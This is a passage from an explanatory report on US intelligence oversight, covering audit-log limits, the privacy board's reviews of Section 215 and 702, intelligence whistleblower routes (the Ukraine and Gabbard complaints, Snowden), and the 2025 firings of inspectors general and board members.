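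The formula also assumes that the auditor picks sessions at random from the whole log. Suppose that there are 50 administrators with 200 sessions each, that one of them is responsible for all 100 improper sessions, and that the auditor reads every session of two administrators chosen at random. The auditor reads 400 sessions instead of 300, but has only a 4 percent chance of picking the administrator responsible. Audits that visit a few field offices at a time have the same weakness when misuse is concentrated in one place, as the mislabeled FBI searches were.

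An auditor can test a log before relying on it by comparing it with a second record that the audited staff do not control, as the inspector general's staff did in 2007 when they compared the FBI's files with its database. The auditor can also run some test sessions and check that each appears in the log. This would catch a feature whose use is not logged, like the FBI's filter, if the auditor knew to test that feature. It would not catch someone who deletes only their own entries. Catching that requires the system to send a copy of each entry, as it is made, to a machine that the administrators cannot alter.

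### What became of the FBI's own auditors

The Office of Internal Auditing, which Barr authorized in 2020, was the FBI's main attempt to catch these problems itself. Its auditors sampled 2,159 searches of surveillance data from the year to March 2021 and found that 82 percent met the legal standard. In a second sample of 558 searches, run between July 2021 and March 2022, 96 percent met it. The office also built tools that let FBI lawyers monitor searches in nearly real time. After the 2024 law passed, it began reviewing every search for information about an American, in parallel with the Justice Department's lawyers.

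The office was never fully staffed. During the inspector general's review, the unit that audited national security work had three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped the FBI from filling them, and the contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026. In March 2025 the FBI told the staff that the office would join its Inspection Division and no longer be led by an assistant director, the rank Barr's order had called for. The assistant director resigned in April. The inspector general praised the staff's work but said it was too early to judge how the move would affect it.

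The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reviewing every search for information about an American, even after their legal duty to do so expired in April 2026. These lawyers are independent of the FBI and report to the court. The inspector general also recommended that the FBI's internal auditors stop repeating that work and check other things. The FBI replied that it would continue working with the department to review every search.

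Cutting the duplication makes sense, because the FBI's auditors and the department's lawyers were reading the same logs. A second reader may notice a breach that the first one missed, but neither group could have found the filter's searches in those logs. The FBI's auditors could add more by testing whether the bureau's systems record everything they should, since they work inside the FBI and the department's lawyers do not have access to its systems. The auditors also did not collect any logs from the FBI's smaller search system until March 2025.

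## The privacy board's reviews of surveillance programs

The privacy board judges whether a counterterrorism program is lawful, whether it works and whether its results justify the loss of privacy. This is a broader job than that of the auditors who read the FBI's searches. They could tell which searches broke the rules, but it was not their job to ask whether the FBI should have the data. The board publishes as much of its reasoning as secrecy rules allow.

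### How a review works

The privacy board's members choose their own subjects, but the board can open a review only when at least three of its five seats are filled. Congress can also ask for a review. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, a bipartisan group of senators asked the board to examine the NSA's phone-records program and its Section 702 collection and to write an unclassified report, according to the board's report on Section 702. Representative Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, also asked it to examine the surveillance court.

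The board then gathers evidence. For the phone-records study, members and staff attended classified briefings, watched the NSA demonstrate the system, and read secret court opinions and inspector general reports. They also heard from lawyers, technologists and privacy groups at public meetings. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, if an agency unreasonably refuses a request for records or an interview, the board complains to the agency's head, who must ensure access. The law provides no further remedy if the head does nothing.

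If the board wants a subpoena for a private company's records, the Attorney General has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not, and must tell the judiciary committees of Congress about any refusal.

The agencies under review check the draft of every oversight report for technical errors and secrets before the board publishes it, according to a staff note reproduced in beSpacific's *Use Of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025). This lets the agencies decide which facts stay classified, but the board can ask them to declassify more. The government declassified over 100 facts at the board's request for the 2014 report on Section 702. Facts that remain secret go into a classified version for officials and Congress. Members who disagree with the majority publish their own statements alongside the report.

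Section 702 falls within the board's counterterrorism remit because the program collects intelligence on terrorists, although it also covers foreign governments, weapons and drugs. In 2015 Congress put covert action out of the board's reach and dropped a planned role for the board in overseeing a new cybersecurity law, as the national security blog emptywheel noted in *With Upcoming David Medine Departure, Will PCLOB Slip Back into Meaninglessness?*

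Agencies do not have to follow the board's advice. If the government goes ahead with a proposal the board advised against, the board must tell Congress, so an agency that ignores the advice risks criticism but no penalty.

### Testing the case for the phone-records program

Officials had defended the phone-records program by citing 54 terrorism cases in which it or Section 702 had contributed to a success, but only 12 involved the phone records. The board examined classified material on those 12 and asked what the records had added to what investigators already knew or could have learned another way. Senate staff had tested the CIA's claims about its interrogations in much the same way.

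The board published its findings on January 23, 2014. According to the report's overview, reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014), the board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. Moalin had not been planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court reviewed the classified record in his case and concluded that it contradicted the impression officials had given of the program's importance.

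The records also sometimes supplied further contacts of people investigators already suspected, but this largely duplicated the FBI's own work. And they helped show that some foreign plots had no link to the United States, which saved investigators time. The board's majority doubted that this justified collecting the whole country's call records.

Officials had also argued that the program could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who had called a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA was already monitoring the safe house, so the government could have traced the calls without collecting everyone's records. The board thought the agencies' main failure was not sharing what they knew.

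The report also showed how many people a search could reach. An analyst started with one suspicious number and could follow its contacts for three steps, or hops. If every number had 75 new contacts, the second hop would add 5,625 numbers and the third would add 421,875. The board recommended stopping at two hops, a limit that President Barack Obama had announced six days before the report came out.

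All five board members agreed that the NSA's telephone records program had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots," according to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014). They split 3 to 2 on whether it was legal and whether to end it. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The majority, led by the chairman, David Medine, argued that the word "relevant" would mean nothing if it covered the whole nation's phone records. The law also authorized the FBI, not the NSA, to collect records, and it did not provide for daily deliveries of records that did not yet exist.

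The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. Surveillance court judges had accepted it many times, and Brand argued that the courts, where both sides could present their case, should decide the question. Cook thought a tool could be valuable even if it had not stopped a plot, for example by helping investigators decide which suspects to pursue first. Members from both sides defended their positions at a Senate hearing in February, published as *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

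Cook had a point about value, since few intelligence tools stop plots by themselves. But the government chose to defend the program with a list of successes that did not support it. In May 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with the board's majority that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

The administration could have ended the program without Congress, and in January 2015 the board pointed out that it had not. The USA FREEDOM Act, enacted that June, ended the NSA's bulk collection under Section 215. It also created a panel of outside experts to advise the surveillance court and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, at least in summary. The board had recommended both kinds of reform, although the advocates it proposed would have had a stronger role.

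Congress departed from the board's advice in one large respect. The board's majority thought the government's existing powers to request particular records were enough, but Congress created a new program under which phone companies kept the records and the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a number the court had approved. By the time the board reviewed this program in 2020, the NSA had shut it down. The NSA had spent about $100 million on it between 2015 and 2019 and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

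### Two reports on Section 702

The board's July 2014 report on Section 702 was much more favorable. Its members agreed that Congress had authorized the collection and that its core was constitutional. They also found better evidence that the program worked. In about 30 of the cases they reviewed, Section 702 had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot.

The members were less comfortable with how much the program collected about Americans. They thought some parts of it, including the searches for Americans' communications, came "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness." Medine and Patricia Wald, a retired federal judge, wanted the surveillance court to approve the terms used in these searches, but the other three did not go that far. All five thought the program's legal limits made it "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent," and they found no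 sign of deliberate abuse.

By the time a new set of members reviewed the program again in 2023, the number of foreign targets had grown from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 246,000 in 2022. The FBI, which in 2014 had not counted its searches for Americans, had since reported millions of them in one year, and auditors had found serious violations. The limits on targeting did not stop FBI employees from searching for an American's messages with a foreigner once the NSA had collected them. The violations did not prove the 2014 board wrong about collection, however, since the FBI was not targeting the Americans concerned.

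All five members of the privacy board thought the Section 702 surveillance program was valuable, according to The Washington Times (2023). The three-member Democratic majority recommended that agencies get the court's approval before reading Americans' communications, although the Biden administration opposed this, as Tucker reported for the Associated Press. The majority also warned against treating the collection of Americans' messages as rare or unimportant, in passages collected in the Brennan Center's *PCLOB Report on FISA Section 702* (2023). The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, refused to join the report. They thought requiring court approval would cripple searches the government needed to stop attacks at home.

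| | 2014 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued the report | All five members, with separate statements | Three members, with two dissenting | Staff, with the approval of the one remaining member |
| Members who wanted court approval of searches for Americans | Two of five | Three of five | No vote |

Support for court approval grew from two members in 2014 to three in 2023, but none of the 2014 members were still on the board, so the increase is weak evidence that new facts changed anyone's mind. The Republicans who saw the 2023 evidence still opposed court approval. The split over the phone-records program also followed party lines, and new facts don't explain it. The findings both parties agreed on, such as the phone records' failure to identify unknown terrorists, therefore carry more weight than the votes on what to do.

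The government accepted many of the board's smaller recommendations. In 2016 the board reported that agencies had at least partly carried out all 22 recommendations from its two 2014 reports, or had taken significant steps toward doing so. In 2018 Congress required every agency with access to the raw data to write separate rules for searching it, and restricted the collection of messages that merely mention a target. The NSA had already stopped this collection in 2017 after breaking the court's rules. In 2024 Congress banned it permanently, as the board's majority had wanted in 2023, but rejected a requirement for court approval of searches.

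The board has made less progress in finding out how many Americans' communications the program collects. In 2014 it asked the NSA for measures that would show this. By 2023 nobody had produced an estimate, so the members were still weighing the program's harm to privacy without knowing how large that harm was.

### Whether the board can test what it endorses

Critics say the board endorses programs it cannot fully examine. Its staff work mainly from what agencies show and send them, whereas inspectors general can often open an agency's files themselves. In 2014, for example, the FBI had no count of its searches, so the board could not have used one to detect a pattern of improper searches. The board's finding of no abuse was therefore weak evidence that none had occurred.

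The board may also have described the program too narrowly. emptywheel's *In Advance of USA Freedom and CISA Fights, PCLOB Pretends Section 702* (2014) accused it of omitting the program's use for cybersecurity, which public documents had already revealed. The board's counterterrorism remit partly explains the omission, but a reader who wanted to know everything the program did would have been misled.

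The board's 2014 report was the first comprehensive unclassified description of how Section 702 worked. For years, the intelligence committees and the surveillance court had known far more about the program than the public did, but they had published little. The report disclosed how many searches for Americans the NSA and the CIA had made and that the FBI kept no such count, information that later critics could use against the government. The phone-records study also shows that the board does not simply approve what agencies do, since it objected to a program that the surveillance court had repeatedly renewed and whose underlying law Congress had twice extended.

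The board was more reliable when it tested a specific claim than when it vouched for an agency's general conduct. It could disprove the claims about the phone records by tracing 12 cases, but confirming that nobody had misused Section 702 would have required complete logs and far more staff.

### Reports without a quorum

The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump fired its three Democratic members, leaving only Williams. She said the board was still "open for business" but acknowledged it could do much less, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. She pointed out that staff had issued recommendations on a CIA program when the board lacked a quorum in 2021 and 2022.

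PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), a policy the board adopted three months before the firings, lets staff finish reviews that the board opened while it had a quorum and publish them as staff reports if every remaining member approves. Without a quorum, staff may not escalate a request for records to an agency's head, and nobody can ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. If Williams left and nobody replaced her, the staff could not issue any oversight reports.

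PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* page lists six staff reports since the firings. They cover facial recognition at airports, safeguards on signals intelligence, the FBI's use of open sources, Section 702, how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, and government efforts against disinformation on social media. The report on threat rankings is classified but has a public summary. The page also carries a notice that any part of the board's older reports that conflicts with the president's executive orders since January 20, 2025 is "inoperative." PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a forum on banks closing customers' accounts and an opinion article in which Williams urged Congress to renew Section 702.

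The most consequential of these reports, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, came out on April 2, 2026, weeks before Section 702 was due to expire. The board's staff concluded that the program remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. They reported that 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on the program. They also reported that the FBI's searches for politicians, journalists and similar people rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

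Supporters of renewal welcomed the report, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) argued that it made a strong case for keeping the law. Civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026) objected that officials were asking Congress to rely on the board while a lawsuit over the firings left the board's legal standing in doubt.

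Much of the staff's evidence is sound. The Justice Department's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion about the FBI's searches, and the staff acknowledged that it was too early to assess the reforms fully. But the report covers only the surveillance procedures that the court approved in 2025, and two weeks before publication the court objected to some of the agencies' filtering tools. The staff judged that the FBI's earlier unlogged filter had probably posed little risk to privacy.

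The staff shared some officials' worry that the FBI might be searching too little, and thought the government might not be using the data enough to vet foreign travelers. These are legitimate concerns for a board that must weigh security against privacy. But in 2023 Williams's views on that balance appeared as a dissent alongside the majority's argument, whereas in 2026 the report needed only her approval and no other member remained to write a dissent.

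## Complaints from insiders

The FBI's auditors, the Senate's investigators and the privacy board worked mostly from records that agencies kept or handed over. An employee on a secret program knows what happens in it and can tell an overseer where to look. US law gives intelligence employees a way to report to Congress, but their complaints go through the head of an agency or the Director of National Intelligence, and sometimes the complaint is about that person.

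### The lawful route

Employees can use this route only for urgent concerns, not for policy disagreements. The U.S. Code section on the inspector general of the intelligence community sets out the version open to every intelligence employee. Employees of the CIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and the FBI can also use similar procedures through their own inspectors general.

The employee sends a written complaint to the inspector general and confirms that they want it to reach Congress. The inspector general has 14 days from that confirmation to judge whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees and may add comments. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees directly, but must first notify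 the Director through the inspector general, then get and follow the Director's instructions for contacting them securely.

| Step | Deadline | How an official named in the complaint could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee complains to the inspector general | None | The Director can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, but must tell the committees why |
| The inspector general judges whether the complaint appears credible | 14 days | Officials can be slow to supply evidence, which may leave the inspector general unable to decide |
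| The Director forwards a credible complaint to the committees | 7 days | The Director can argue that the law does not require it |
| If the complaint is not found credible, the employee asks the Director how to contact the committees securely | None | The Director can leave the request unanswered |
| The committees read the complaint and ask for the evidence behind it | None | The Director can black out passages, limit who reads it or withhold the evidence |

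The employee has little recourse if the Director stalls, because the law bars courts from reviewing any action that the Director or the inspector general takes under this procedure. The employee may tell the committees that the complaint exists and its submission date, but not its contents.

Most agency heads can recuse themselves from a complaint. Under a parallel U.S. Code section, the agency head alone decides whether a complaint creates a conflict of interest. If it does, the agency head must return it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence instead. The section on the intelligence community's own inspector general has no such provision, so a complaint about the Director goes to the Director.

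In December 2024 Congress made the route somewhat safer and opened it to former employees. An employee who learns of a program without having access to it can now describe it to an inspector general without breaking secrecy laws, if they follow security procedures.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In a phone call on July 25, 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, and Biden's son. An intelligence employee who had heard about the call from colleagues filed a complaint on August 12. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, judged that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible, and sent it on August 26 to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. By law, Maguire had until September 2 to forward it to Congress.

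The acting Director of National Intelligence asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to send the complaint to Congress, and on September 3 the office told him he did not. In the public version of its opinion, *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the office explained that an urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority, and that the president's remarks to a foreign leader did not.

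That was a plausible reading of the definition, since a diplomatic call is not obviously an intelligence activity. But the complaint also mentioned Attorney General William Barr, whose department wrote the opinion. The law gave the inspector general 14 days to judge a complaint and the Director seven days to forward it. It did not provide for a third office to decide, between those two steps, that the complaint did not qualify.

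On September 9 Atkinson wrote to the House intelligence committee that there was an urgent concern it had not received, but he did not send Congress the complaint itself. The committee issued a subpoena, and newspapers reported that the complaint involved the president and a foreign leader. On September 24 the Senate called unanimously for its release, and the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, announced an impeachment inquiry. The administration gave the complaint to the intelligence committees the next day, about three weeks late. The complaint might have stayed secret if Atkinson had accepted the opinion and kept quiet.

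The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. On April 3 Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson, and immediately put him on leave. He told reporters the next day that Atkinson had done a terrible job and taken a "fake report" to Congress.

The case left several legal questions open, including whether whistleblowers had a right to anonymity and who had the final say on what counted as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022). Congress settled the second question in March 2022 by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide. That December, it widened the definition of an urgent concern to cover intelligence activities across the federal government, not only those under the Director. A future Director could still refuse to forward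 a complaint, but could no longer rely on a Justice Department opinion that it was not urgent.

### The 2026 attack on the inspector general

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, reopened the dispute on April 13, 2026, when she released Atkinson's investigative files and transcripts of his closed testimony. In her office's press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), she accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy against the president.

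According to the release, Atkinson interviewed only four people: the complainant, a colleague who had helped inform the complaint, and two character references. None had heard the call. Atkinson knew from the start that a record of the call existed but never asked for it. The complainant also hid an earlier contact with Democratic staff of the House intelligence committee from Atkinson's investigators, and admitted it only in October 2019. Gabbard argued that Atkinson had exceeded his authority by ignoring the Justice Department's opinion.

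Some of this criticism is fair. Atkinson could have asked for the record of the call, though the White House might have refused. He would also have wanted to know about the contact with congressional staff when he weighed the complainant's motives. But the law required him to judge quickly whether the complaint appeared credible, and it did not require firsthand knowledge. Atkinson told the House committee that he had not investigated whether the alleged events took place. The White House's record of the call, published on September 25, 2019, confirmed that Trump had made the request to Zelensky.

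The charge about his authority is weaker. In 2019 the law did not specify who had final authority, and Congress later sided with inspectors general. The release accuses Atkinson of transmitting the complaint to Congress, but its account of his September 9 letter says only that he told the committee the complaint existed.

ODNI also quoted from the complainant's interviews, including a statement about party registration, though the release did not name the complainant. Still, employees considering a complaint now know that a later Director may publish what they tell an inspector general in confidence.

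### The complaint about Director Gabbard

By then Gabbard was the subject of a complaint that had gone through the same office. The complainant accused her of restricting the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and alleged that an agency's lawyers had failed, also for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. According to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2026), the lawyers were in Gabbard's own office.

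The fullest chronology comes from Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal organization that represents the complainant, so it gives one side's account. The chronology quotes extensively from a letter to Congress by Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint |
| May 21 | The employee completes the complaint with highly classified evidence |
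| June 4 | Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they appear credible |
| June 6 | The employee asks for directions on contacting the committees, and Johnson's office passes the request to the Director's lawyers |
| June 9 | Johnson finds, on new evidence, that the claim about restricted distribution does not appear credible; she still cannot assess the claim about the unreported crime |
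| November 21 | The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard and copy in both intelligence committees |
| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard approves sending the complaint to Congress |
| February 2 | Fox writes to the committees and makes the complaint available to the Gang of Eight |

The inspector general's office met its 14-day deadline exactly. The complaint was then delayed for 241 days after the employee asked for directions, although the office pressed the Director's lawyers for an answer at least once a month.

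Fox confirmed in his letter that the employee still had the right to contact Congress despite Johnson's change of mind. The employee's lawyers say they learned of Johnson's June 9 finding only from that letter, although the law requires an inspector general to notify a complainant of each step within three days. Fox would not have called the complaint urgent himself, but he respected his predecessor's decision and sent it on. He had previously worked as an aide in Gabbard's office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, so a less scrupulous inspector general in his position might have withdrawn the finding.

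Some members of Congress also worried about Gabbard's influence over the office. In June 2025, the *Washington Post* revealed that she had placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the office on May 9 while he continued to report to her. Her press secretary said Kirk had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by the office's staff. Whistleblower Aid does not claim that Kirk handled the complaint.

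### Explanations for the delay

The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reports that Gabbard called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie." She said she had never possessed it and had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it. She said the inspector general had kept it in a safe because the complainant had included highly sensitive intelligence in it instead of only referring to that intelligence.

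*Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), a CNN article, reported two further explanations from Fox's letter. The Director's general counsel told Fox in October that complicated classification had contributed to the delay. In December, Gabbard told him that she had not known about the problem and promised directions as soon as practicable. By then, the employee's lawyers had sent her their November letter through Fox's office.

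The intelligence was unusually sensitive. Fox wrote that only one earlier urgent concern, in 2020, had required hand delivery to Congress, and that the agency involved would normally describe such intelligence only orally to the Gang of Eight. The parties disagree about who put the intelligence in the complaint. The employee's lawyers say the original page did not contain it, and that investigators asked for the evidence and explained how to submit it.

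Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, argued that the law had required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days, the sum of the 14-day and seven-day deadlines. Gabbard replied that the 21-day deadline applied only to complaints that an inspector general had found credible. Her reading is better because the law provides a separate route for complaints not found credible, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* also describes forwarding only credible ones.

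But the separate route depended on directions from Gabbard's office, and the office did not give any. Her general counsel pointed out in February that the law set no deadline for giving them. Secrecy might justify spending several weeks on a safe way to share the complaint. It is a poor explanation for almost eight months, since the office eventually chose to deliver the complaint by hand to be read on the spot, without notes. Gabbard may have been unaware of the request, as she said, but that would mean her own lawyers could stall a complaint about her without any decision from her.

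### The report that Congress could not see

The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees dismissed the complaint within days. Senator Tom Cotton agreed with Johnson that it was not credible, and thought it was an attempt by the president's critics to undermine policies they disliked. Representative Rick Crawford thought its author wanted to smear Gabbard. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, replied that nobody could fairly reach that conclusion from such a heavily redacted document.

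Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege," according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat, called this unprecedented for an intelligence report. On February 24, they asked Gabbard whether the president himself had asserted the privilege, when, and on what basis.

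Press reports offered a possible explanation for the secrecy. *The Guardian*, citing Bakaj, said that the NSA had intercepted a conversation in which two foreign intelligence figures discussed someone close to Trump. It also reported that Gabbard had taken a paper copy of the NSA's report to the White House chief of staff and told the agency not to publish it. Nextgov/FCW could not verify this account, and noted that foreigners who suspect surveillance may say misleading things. The *Wall Street Journal* identified the person they discussed as Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm that, but they argued that the privilege could not cover Kushner because he was not a senior official.

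Even if the reports are right, the privilege claim seems weak. Executive privilege usually protects the deliberations of the president and senior advisers. Gabbard's discussions with the White House about the intelligence might qualify, but a conversation between two foreigners would not. The claim still kept the report from members of Congress, at least for the time being, so they could not test either Johnson's finding or the complainant's allegation.

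The complainant had also asked for directions 263 days before Warner and Himes wrote, and was still waiting for them. The complainant's lawyers had threatened to sue, but the ban on court review would have been an obstacle. They might have argued that the ban covers only an "action taken" and that ignoring a request is not an action.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that Cotton introduced in May, would close this gap by letting an employee contact the committees without the Director's directions if none came within seven days. Under that rule, the employee who filed the complaint about Gabbard could have contacted the committees from June 14, 2025. The change would also apply to the CIA's procedure, but the bill's section on whistleblowers does not change the parallel procedure for the Pentagon and the FBI. Nor would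 that section help the committees obtain the evidence behind a complaint.

### Whether Snowden had a lawful alternative

Edward Snowden, the best-known insider of the past two decades, did not use this route. He was working for an NSA contractor when he gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. He said he had raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors and that contractors had no safe way to complain. The NSA said it had found only one relevant message, an April 2013 email in which he asked its lawyers whether a presidential order could override a statute. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had ignored lawful routes and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

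The U.S. Code (2013) allowed contractors such as Snowden to take urgent concerns to an inspector general, but their protection from reprisal was much less certain. President Obama's 2012 directive protecting intelligence whistleblowers did not clearly cover contractors' staff, and Congress explicitly protected them only in 2018. Snowden could have complained lawfully and still lost his job and clearance.

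He also had reason to doubt that complaining was safe. In 2002 several former NSA employees had complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about a wasteful surveillance project, and Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had helped the inquiry. In 2007 the FBI searched their homes while looking for the source of the *New York Times* report on warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors charged Drake with serious crimes in 2010, then dropped those charges in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor. The charges were over classified material he had allegedly kept after contact with a reporter, not over his help to the inspector general, but they still discouraged others from coming forward.

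If Snowden had complained internally that the phone-records program was illegal, the complaint would probably have failed even if nobody had punished him for it. The surveillance court had approved the program repeatedly, and the intelligence committees already knew about it. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that Snowden should have come to him, and suggested that his office could have explained what Snowden had misunderstood. An inspector general who thought the program lawful was unlikely to call the complaint an urgent concern. An appeals court ruled against the program in 2015, but in a lawsuit that depended on Snowden's disclosures.

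Snowden later said that James Clapper's false answer to Senator Ron Wyden in March 2013 had been a breaking point, although Snowden had first approached journalists months earlier. A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is an urgent concern, so Snowden could have reported it to the intelligence community's inspector general, though that procedure offers no way to inform the public. The inspector general would have had to send a credible complaint to Clapper himself, as Director of National Intelligence, to forward to congressional committees whose members already knew the truth.

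The lawful complaint route would have suited some of Snowden's other material better. He disclosed an internal NSA audit that counted 2,776 violations of surveillance rules in the year to March 2012. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, did not receive it until the *Washington Post* asked her staff about it in 2013. A lawful complaint could have brought the audit to her committee without exposing any secrets to foreign governments.

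## Who appoints, pays, removes and reviews the overseers

President Trump fired Michael Atkinson in 2020 over the Ukraine complaint, and the law allowed it. How far overseers can risk angering the people they check depends on who appoints them, pays them, can fire them and investigates complaints about them. The president holds most of this power over inspectors general and the privacy board, whose job is to check his own branch of government. Congress has passed rules to limit his influence, and the Trump administration has tested most of them since January 2025.

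### The protections on paper

The president can fire a Senate-confirmed inspector general for any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' written notice. Since 2022 the notice has had to give detailed reasons specific to the case. Congress cannot block the removal, but it has a month to object, hold a hearing or delay the president's other nominees.

In his first term, Trump sometimes fired an inspector general and temporarily put an ally in charge. Congress responded in 2022 by limiting who can run an office while its top post is vacant. The "first assistant," normally the deputy, takes over unless the president names someone else. The president can choose only another inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office who had worked there for more than 90 days before the vacancy. He must also send Congress detailed reasons for the choice.

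Members of the privacy board serve staggered six-year terms and can stay for up to a year afterwards if nobody has replaced them. Congress deleted an earlier provision under which members served at the president's "pleasure," as two former members argued in a brief summarized in MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). But Congress did not expressly forbid the president to fire them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

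### The inspectors general fired in January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office fired a large group of inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities." Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of the inspectors general sued, led by Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general. They argued that Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the specific reasons that the law required, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

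On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost undoubtedly violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the eight. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later repair. Trump could have fired them again after giving proper notice, and Reyes did not think that losing 30 days in office was irreparable harm. She postponed a final decision on whether the firings were illegal, and on remedies such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment.

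The ruling leaves the notice requirement with little force against a president who ignores it. Reyes weighed the harm to the fired officials, but the notice exists mainly for Congress. Congress was not a party to the case, although a group of senators filed a brief. Even if the inspectors general win, they would probably receive only some pay, which is unlikely to deter a future president.

The limits on acting replacements have held up much better. Jack Goldsmith, who found flaws in Stellar Wind's legal basis when he headed the Office of Legal Counsel, examined the appointments in Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*. As far as Goldsmith could tell, every time Trump passed over a first assistant, he chose someone who qualified under the 2022 law and explained the choice to Congress in writing. Trump added in the letters that they were not "a concession that the Congress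 can limit my power" to remove officials. When Goldsmith wrote in the spring of 2026, most of the Senate-confirmed posts were vacant, and career staff or other eligible officials were running those offices.

Senate confirmation has proved a weaker safeguard. By then the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees, including the inspectors general of the CIA, the Pentagon and the intelligence community. Goldsmith judged that most had ties to the administration and seemed uncommitted to their independence. T. March Bell, the health department's inspector general, described the role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and the department's head. Platte Moring, Storch's successor at the Pentagon, put on hold a staff proposal to evaluate military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. He wanted to consult the Pentagon's leaders first and feared that the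 review "could become highly political."

Goldsmith concluded that acting inspectors general chosen under the 2022 law were, on balance, better than confirmed loyalists, even though Congress designed the confirmation process to produce stronger inspectors general. But the president can replace an acting inspector general by getting a nominee through the Senate.

### The privacy board in court

On January 21, 2025, the White House told two Democratic members of the privacy board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or be fired. Trump had nominated both in 2018. They refused, were fired and sued, but the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the suit. LeBlanc and Felten's complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, alleged that the "sole purpose" of the firings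 was to deprive the board of a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public.

The court had to decide whether a law that gives members fixed terms also protects them from removal when it does not say so. Judge Reggie Walton, who had criticized the NSA as a surveillance court judge in 2009, ruled on May 21, 2025 that it did. He reasoned that the board's design implied this protection, because members whom the president could fire at will would be beholden to the people they oversee, The Record reported. He ordered the board to take both men back.

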